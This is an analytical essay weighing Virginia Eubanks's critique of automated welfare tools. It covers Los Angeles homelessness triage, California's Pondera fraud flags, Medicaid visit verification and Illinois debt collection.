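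The county has replaced the survey. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that Black people tended to get lower vulnerability scores, although they made up 30 percent of the homeless population and only 9 percent of the county's. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which runs the system, acknowledged "troubling racial disparities". Researchers had been working on a revision since 2020 and set it out in the USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). By April 2026 staff were learning to use a 19-item questionnaire for adults, described in a *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* flyer. The new tool also assesses vulnerability, so Los Angeles has changed its questions but still uses triage, ranking people by need when there isn't enough help for all.

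### Does the ranking hide a political choice?

Designers of all three systems in her book told Eubanks that they were doing triage. She responded at Wharton that the need to triage is itself "a political decision". She argues that governments choose to leave housing scarce, and that ranking people makes this choice look technical, which reduces public pressure to end the scarcity.

Recent budgets support the claim that scarcity is a choice. Funding for temporary rental subsidies in Los Angeles fell from $240 million to $123 million in a year, and LAHSA cited that cut as a reason for the rise in homelessness. According to LAHSA, the federal housing department suspended all its funding to the agency in June 2026 while it investigated alleged mismanagement. Officials made both decisions without an algorithm.

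But the choice isn't entirely local, and more money hasn't ended the shortage so far. The region's homeless services doubled their beds between 2016 and 2025, to about 69,600, but the number of homeless people in the city still rose by 59 percent between 2016 and 2026. LAHSA says that for every person it housed over the past year, about 2.3 newly homeless people came looking for help. Officials and experts attribute much of this to high rents. A county could spend far more and still have to decide who gets housing.

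There is less evidence that the ranking hides the housing shortage. The Los Angeles Times quoted an information packet that told staff not to volunteer the score or explain the scoring to the people being ranked, but keeping scores from them doesn't conceal the shortage from everyone else. Eubanks told the UAlbany podcast that there were encampments in just about every neighborhood and that the crisis was obvious anywhere in Los Angeles.

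Los Angeles voters also kept paying for housing after coordinated entry began. They approved a $1.2 billion housing bond in 2016 and tax measures in 2017, 2022 and 2024 that together raised about $6 billion more. They might have demanded even more without the ranking, but Los Angeles is a poor example of software and austerity developing together. Indiana is a better one, because its officials set out to save money and fewer people got aid as a result.

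### Who should choose, if not the machine

Eubanks accepts that caseworkers never shared their empathy evenly. She told NPR that public assistance has long steered Black and brown people away from its more helpful programs. A family whose caseworker disliked them might well have preferred a call center. The Los Angeles scores show that a common questionnaire doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. But researchers could find the disparity in those scores and try to correct it, which is harder to do with the private judgments of hundreds of caseworkers.

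When there aren't enough homes, someone has to decide who gets one. Before coordinated entry, vacancies in Los Angeles went to whoever came first, according to *Coordinated Entry System*, an account by Home For Good, the initiative that ran the pilot. First come, first served favors people who can keep a phone charged and turn up on time, and a person in a psychotic crisis would often lose out. Home For Good says the pilot reached highly vulnerable people whom the old system had missed, though it was judging its own project. A lottery would treat everyone alike and require no intrusive questions, but it would ignore need.

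When Wharton's interviewer asked what Los Angeles should do instead, Eubanks challenged the need to ration housing and didn't propose another way to choose who gets it. Her answer is reasonable for a legislature, but it doesn't help a caseworker with one vacancy this week. Her objections to the survey are easier to act on, since a county could rank people without sharing their answers with the police or counting jail as housing.

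### Does delegating make a decision easier?

The idea of an empathy override also makes a psychological claim, that people will accept outcomes from a machine that they would balk at causing themselves. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested something close to this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). They had people instruct a machine to carry out tasks in which cheating earned more money. People asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal instead of telling it exactly what to do.

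Similarly, Indiana's contract set targets for timeliness, and some workers met them by recommending denials, so nobody needed to order a worker to cut off a cancer patient. But the people in the experiments were cheating for their own gain, while a welfare official usually gains nothing from refusing a family. The experiments also measured what people asked for, not how guilty they felt. A closer test would have caseworkers turn down real or realistic applicants with and without a score, then measure how readily they reopened a doubtful case. The call screeners in Allegheny often disagreed with their tool, which suggests that workers don't always stop using their own judgment when they're given a score.

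Eubanks has suggested that the tools could have the opposite effect. At Wharton she said that they make poverty and racism "so concrete and so visible that they really call us to a moral reckoning". This seems to conflict with the fear that they help people look away, but both could be true, depending on what the agency publishes. A homeless man can't learn from a secret score why he is still outside. If the county reported each year how many of its highest-ranked people it had failed to house, voters could use the same ranking to measure the shortage.

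## The warning that tools tested on poor people will reach everyone

In 2000 Eubanks asked a young mother on public assistance about her new electronic benefit card. The woman, whom Eubanks calls Dorothy Allen, had helped her design a computer lab at the Troy YWCA. States had to adopt these cards by October 2002, according to the privacy group EPIC. Allen said hers was more convenient than paper food stamps and perhaps a little less embarrassing at the checkout. But her caseworker could call up a list of every place she had spent money, and would ask why she bought groceries at the corner store when the supermarket was cheaper.

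Eubanks looked so shocked, she told UVA Data Points, that Allen grabbed her knee and laughed at her for two minutes. Then Allen grew quieter and said middle-class people should pay attention to what was happening to people like her, "because they're coming for you next."

By 2014 Eubanks had written an article called "Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance? Ask Poor Communities", which Michigan Radio (2014) covered. That same year, Maine's governor, Paul LePage, published more than 3,000 benefit card transactions and used purchases at strip clubs, liquor stores and bars to argue for limiting aid, according to New America's *How big data is helping states kick poor people off welfare* (2018). LePage could do this because the state issued the cards, but he had no similar record of purchases by people who claim tax relief on a mortgage.

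### Low-rights environments

Eubanks explains Allen's warning with the idea of a "low-rights environment", a setting where few people expect anyone's rights to be respected. Her main example is welfare offices, but she also mentions public housing, migrants and communities of color. People there often have to trade one human right for another, such as privacy for food. A mother can refuse to give the state her data, but then she gets no food stamps, and if she can't feed her children, she risks a child protection investigation. Eubanks says that giving up data this way may be officially voluntary but isn't truly consensual.

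Agencies can therefore test tools there with little resistance. "But once they're tested there, they'll come for everyone," she said on Knowledge at Wharton. She says less about how the tools spread. Presumably a contractor can sell a system more easily once one agency has used it, and officials grow used to it. That would be enough to move a tool from food stamps to unemployment insurance, unless the people in the new program can stop it.

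At Wharton in 2018, she said the next targets would be Social Security, disability, unemployment insurance and Medicare. She called these "middle-class entitlement programs" because people generally qualify through work, age or disability and don't have to be poor. As evidence, she cited a Trump administration budget proposal to save $189 billion in these programs over ten years by reducing improper payments. She took this to mean that the government would collect and share more data, and buy some of it from commercial brokers.

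### Unemployment insurance: the forecast's best case

Her forecast was most accurate about unemployment insurance, though it partly described what was already happening. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan had used an automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. California followed during the pandemic, in a program that covered 82 percent of the state's workers.

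The state's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired Pondera Solutions, whose FraudCaster software scores people on how likely they are to commit fraud. Pondera reviewed nearly 10 million claims and flagged 1.1 million. The department stopped payments on all 1.1 million without warning, and about 600,000 turned out to be legitimate.

Eubanks told this story in a 2022 lecture in Brisbane, transcribed in the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society's *Policing Insecurity* (2022). In the transcript, she dates the screening to December 2022 and credits the 600,000 figure to a "strike team" appointed by the governor. But that team delivered its findings in September 2020, three months before the screening began (Richardson and Pahlka, *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations*, 2020). The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving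 California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) gives both the correct date, December 2020, and the 600,000 figure.

Eubanks said that the software had a false positive rate of 55 percent and was "worse than flipping a coin". The 55 percent is the share of flags that were wrong (600,000 of 1.1 million). A false positive rate is normally the share of legitimate claims that a tool flags. If the other 500,000 flagged claims were all fraudulent and Pondera missed no fraud, that leaves 9.5 million legitimate claims, of which the software flagged about 6 percent.

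Flipping a coin for each claim would have flagged half of them, honest or not. These assumptions put fraud at 5 percent of claims, so only 5 percent of the flags would be right.

| | Pondera's software | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 1.1 million | 5 million |
| Legitimate claims flagged | 600,000 | 4.75 million |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 55% | 95% |
| Share of legitimate claims flagged | 6% | 50% |

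These assumptions favor the software. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO Report Overview* (2022) points out that many honest workers may never have verified their identity, because they had already used up their benefits or had given up in frustration. If half of the unverified claims were honest, 77 percent of the flags were wrong. Pondera may also have missed some fraud, but flags assigned by coin toss would be right more often than Pondera's only if more than 45 percent of all claims were fraudulent. Eubanks said that Pondera's chief executive believed 75 percent of pandemic benefit applications were fraudulent, a rate at which the coin's flags would have been right more often, but she called that figure "insanely inflated".

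Eubanks put the fraud rate at 5 percent at most, but that counts only the claims Pondera caught, so the true rate could be higher. The rate also looks higher when measured in dollars. The state suspected fraud in about $20 billion of the $181 billion it paid out, or 11 percent. But 94 percent of that suspected fraud was in temporary federal programs that lacked the usual safeguards. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks fraud normally affects less than 1 percent of claims in the state's own program, which supports her view that officials exaggerate fraud.

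Even with the arithmetic corrected, more than 600,000 unemployed people went several weeks without payments during the pandemic. At the average benefit of about $330 a week, three missed weeks would come to roughly $1,000 per person. The Legislative Analyst's Office said the department could have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their payments. That would have let some thieves collect another month of benefits, but most honest claimants could have kept theirs.

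The department did more damage with an ordinary paperwork rule. It disqualified 3.4 million claims, mostly because workers hadn't sent in identity documents or the department hadn't processed them. At the time, each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 of the disqualified workers appealed, and 78 percent won.

California kept using Pondera to check new claims through 2022, according to EDD's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2023). The company also works in programs for poor people. Eubanks found that it had a contract with Nevada's human services department, and that its software could flag food stamp users who traveled a long way to buy groceries. The company sold to both kinds of program, but Eubanks didn't say which came first, so this doesn't prove that the tool spread from welfare.

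### Medicare, Social Security and disability

Medicare insures people over 65 and some younger disabled people. In June 2025 the federal agency that runs it announced a pilot called WISeR, to start in six states in January 2026. Companies would use AI to help review certain treatments before Medicare agreed to pay for them, a process known as prior authorization. The companies would earn a share of the savings. A clinician would still have to make any decision to refuse payment.

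Eubanks was right that automated screening would reach Medicare, but it didn't take the route she described. Private insurers, including those that run Medicare's private plans, had required prior authorization for decades, and the government was bringing that commercial practice into a public program.

Eubanks's best-known case involving Social Security began in September 2018, when the Illinois Department of Human Services wrote to Dreama Richardson, a woman of about 72, about welfare she had received in 1988 and 1989. The department claimed it had overpaid her $2,500 in cash assistance and $1,632 in food stamps because she hadn't reported her teenage daughter's wages from Taco Bell. If she didn't pay within 60 days, the state would refer the debt to the Treasury Offset Program, which could take money from her Social Security check, her only income.

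Her daughter, Star, hadn't been living with her at the time. Star's ex-husband swore in an affidavit that she had secretly been living with him. The state brought no evidence to the hearing because its paperwork didn't go back that far. Richardson still lost, because the hearing officer ruled that she should have appealed within 90 days of a notice dated October 1989, which she said she had never seen. A collection system had been extended to a middle-class program, but only to take money from someone who had once been on welfare.

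Eubanks's disability case is also about people on Medicaid. Federal law requires "electronic visit verification" for Medicaid-funded personal care in people's homes. An app on the care worker's phone usually records when and where each shift starts and ends, and which tasks the worker did. Arkansas introduced it in April 2021, under threat of losing some federal money, and set a maximum distance from the client's home for clocking in and out. The app flags a worker who is beyond that distance.

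Melissa Harvill is paid to care for her partner, Kevin Hoover, six to eight hours a day. Before the app, she could take him to therapy or to see friends during a shift. After it arrived, they joked that they lived inside an invisible dog fence. Arkansas told Eubanks that the alerts were informational and didn't stop anyone from being paid for time away from home. But the fear of losing pay may be enough to keep people at home. In a 2020 survey across 36 states by the National Council on Independent Living, a third of respondents said they stayed home more because of it.

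The newest checks are also aimed at people with low incomes. A federal law passed in July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. States must start by January 2027 unless the federal government gives them more time, and they must use data such as payroll records where they can before asking for documents. Good data matching could spare people a lot of forms. But the law also makes many of these adults renew their coverage every six months, and frequent renewals did the most damage in Indiana.

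### The left hand of policing

Eubanks grouped her Brisbane cases under the phrase "the left hand of policing". The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called social workers, teachers and family counselors the left hand of the state. Most people now take the right hand to mean the police and the army, though Eubanks noted that Bourdieu meant technocrats. She argues that the left hand can also do police work, when agencies treat people who receive or provide care as suspects.

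She illustrated this by describing her debate in New Zealand with Tim Dare, Allegheny's ethics reviewer. By her account, he agreed that American police should never use such algorithms because their data is too racist, but he accepted them in child protection, which he saw as a supportive system. Eubanks answered that parents under investigation find it both supportive and terrifying.

She also thinks policing poor people can bring in money. She said the Treasury program collects an average of $300 million a year from unemployment debts alone, and that care workers often do unpaid work that an app can't record. She borrows the term "predatory inclusion" from Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor, who used it to describe how lenders sought out poor Black home buyers because these buyers were likely to fall behind on payments. If the systems work this way, removing bias won't be enough, because an agency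 could still cut everyone off equally.

This account fits Richardson's case well, but it weakens the warning that the tools will reach everyone. If agencies and companies pursue poor people because the poor can't afford to fight back, they have less reason to pursue people who can.

### Do the tools really start with poor people?

Lenders and insurers were grading their customers long before welfare agencies bought fraud scores. In *The Digital Poorhouse*, an extract from her book, Eubanks (2018) acknowledges that credit and insurance decisions often relied on actuarial methods forty years earlier, although people still had the final say. Pondera's software draws on the credit bureau TransUnion and the data broker LexisNexis, so welfare offices also receive records about ordinary consumers. Tools and data move in both directions, and a middle-class person could learn as much about the future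 from an insurance company as from a food stamp office.

People with more power may also win exemptions. One of Eubanks's historical examples suggests this, although she uses it to show that poor people serve as test subjects. When laws stopped medical schools from paying for stolen middle-class corpses, states gave the schools bodies from poorhouse graveyards instead.

There were enough unemployed workers in California to get some attention. The governor had appointed the strike team because of the backlog of claims, and in September 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office spoke to two state Assembly committees about the frozen payments. Richardson had only a volunteer lawyer and her daughter to help her. A tool that reaches both groups can still do far more lasting harm to the one with fewer ways to fight it.

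### Warning the middle class

It is also uncomfortable to ask middle-class people to care about welfare recipients because they themselves might be next. The New Inquiry's *Privacy for Whom?*, a review covering Eubanks's book, challenges the liberal idea that government surveillance threatens everyone alike, since poor people have never had much privacy to lose. Eubanks has sometimes invited this objection. The headline of a 2021 interview listed on her website compares poor and working families to canaries in the mine, which miners kept to save themselves.

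Eubanks told UVA Data Points that the conversation with Allen changed her work because it showed her how differently people experience the same technology depending on how much power they have, not because she wanted to warn the middle class. This describes her reporting well, though at Wharton she did present the warning as a lesson for people who aren't poor.

Her better reply is that the line between poor people and everyone else is less fixed than most people think. In the online discussion *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (Davidow, Eubanks and McCorduck, 2018), she wrote that 51 percent of Americans fall below the poverty line at some point between the ages of 20 and 64. By her figures, two thirds use means-tested aid at some point, not counting reduced-price school lunches. According to Princeton CITP, she said at her book launch that many never admit it and so never organize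 for better services. She wants "universal floors", a basic level of support for everyone, instead of tests of who deserves help.

On this view, most people will encounter the tools even if their use doesn't spread, because most people will pass through the programs that already use them. But someone who gets food stamps for six months after losing a job has much less contact with the tools than someone who depends on food stamps for twenty years.

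Eubanks's next book, *Not a Number*, also points to concentrated harm. It is due on 26 January 2027 and contains sixteen first-person stories from around the world. Sara Peavey of Albuquerque spent years fighting what she calls the "Department of Decisions" for mental health care. Lucy, a mother in Britain, had to attend child protection hearings and bond with her toddler over Zoom during the lockdowns. John Otajar, an elder in rural Uganda, lost out on benefits because officials had recorded the wrong birth date. María Medina in Colombia lost health care and income support when a changed algorithm no longer classified her as poor.

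The publisher's description suggests that similar problems have occurred in several countries, but mostly among people who already depended on the state. Because the collection is about welfare, its stories come mostly from that group, so it can't show how often other people suffer the same treatment. Not all four cases required advanced software either, since a clerk with a paper file could have made the mistake about Otajar's age.

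### Two questions for designers

Eubanks calls her two-question Hippocratic oath for designers a little silly. But she told Adler-Bell (2018), in *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, "don't do it" if a tool doesn't increase poor people's self-determination or if nobody would tolerate its use on anyone else.

The first question would forbid too much if applied as a strict rule. A simple income check doesn't give anyone more control over their life, but a means-tested program can't run without one. The question is more useful for comparing designs. A care app that recorded hours but not locations would leave Hoover freer to go out, and a fraud check that gave people notice would let them keep paying their rent while they found their documents.

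The second question is in tension with her warning, because it assumes that better-off people would refuse what poor people have to accept. If every tool reached everyone, the question would no longer be useful. It is still quite useful for Richardson's debt. The federal government normally has ten years to collect a tax debt after assessing it, and Illinois tried to collect from Richardson nearly thirty years later.
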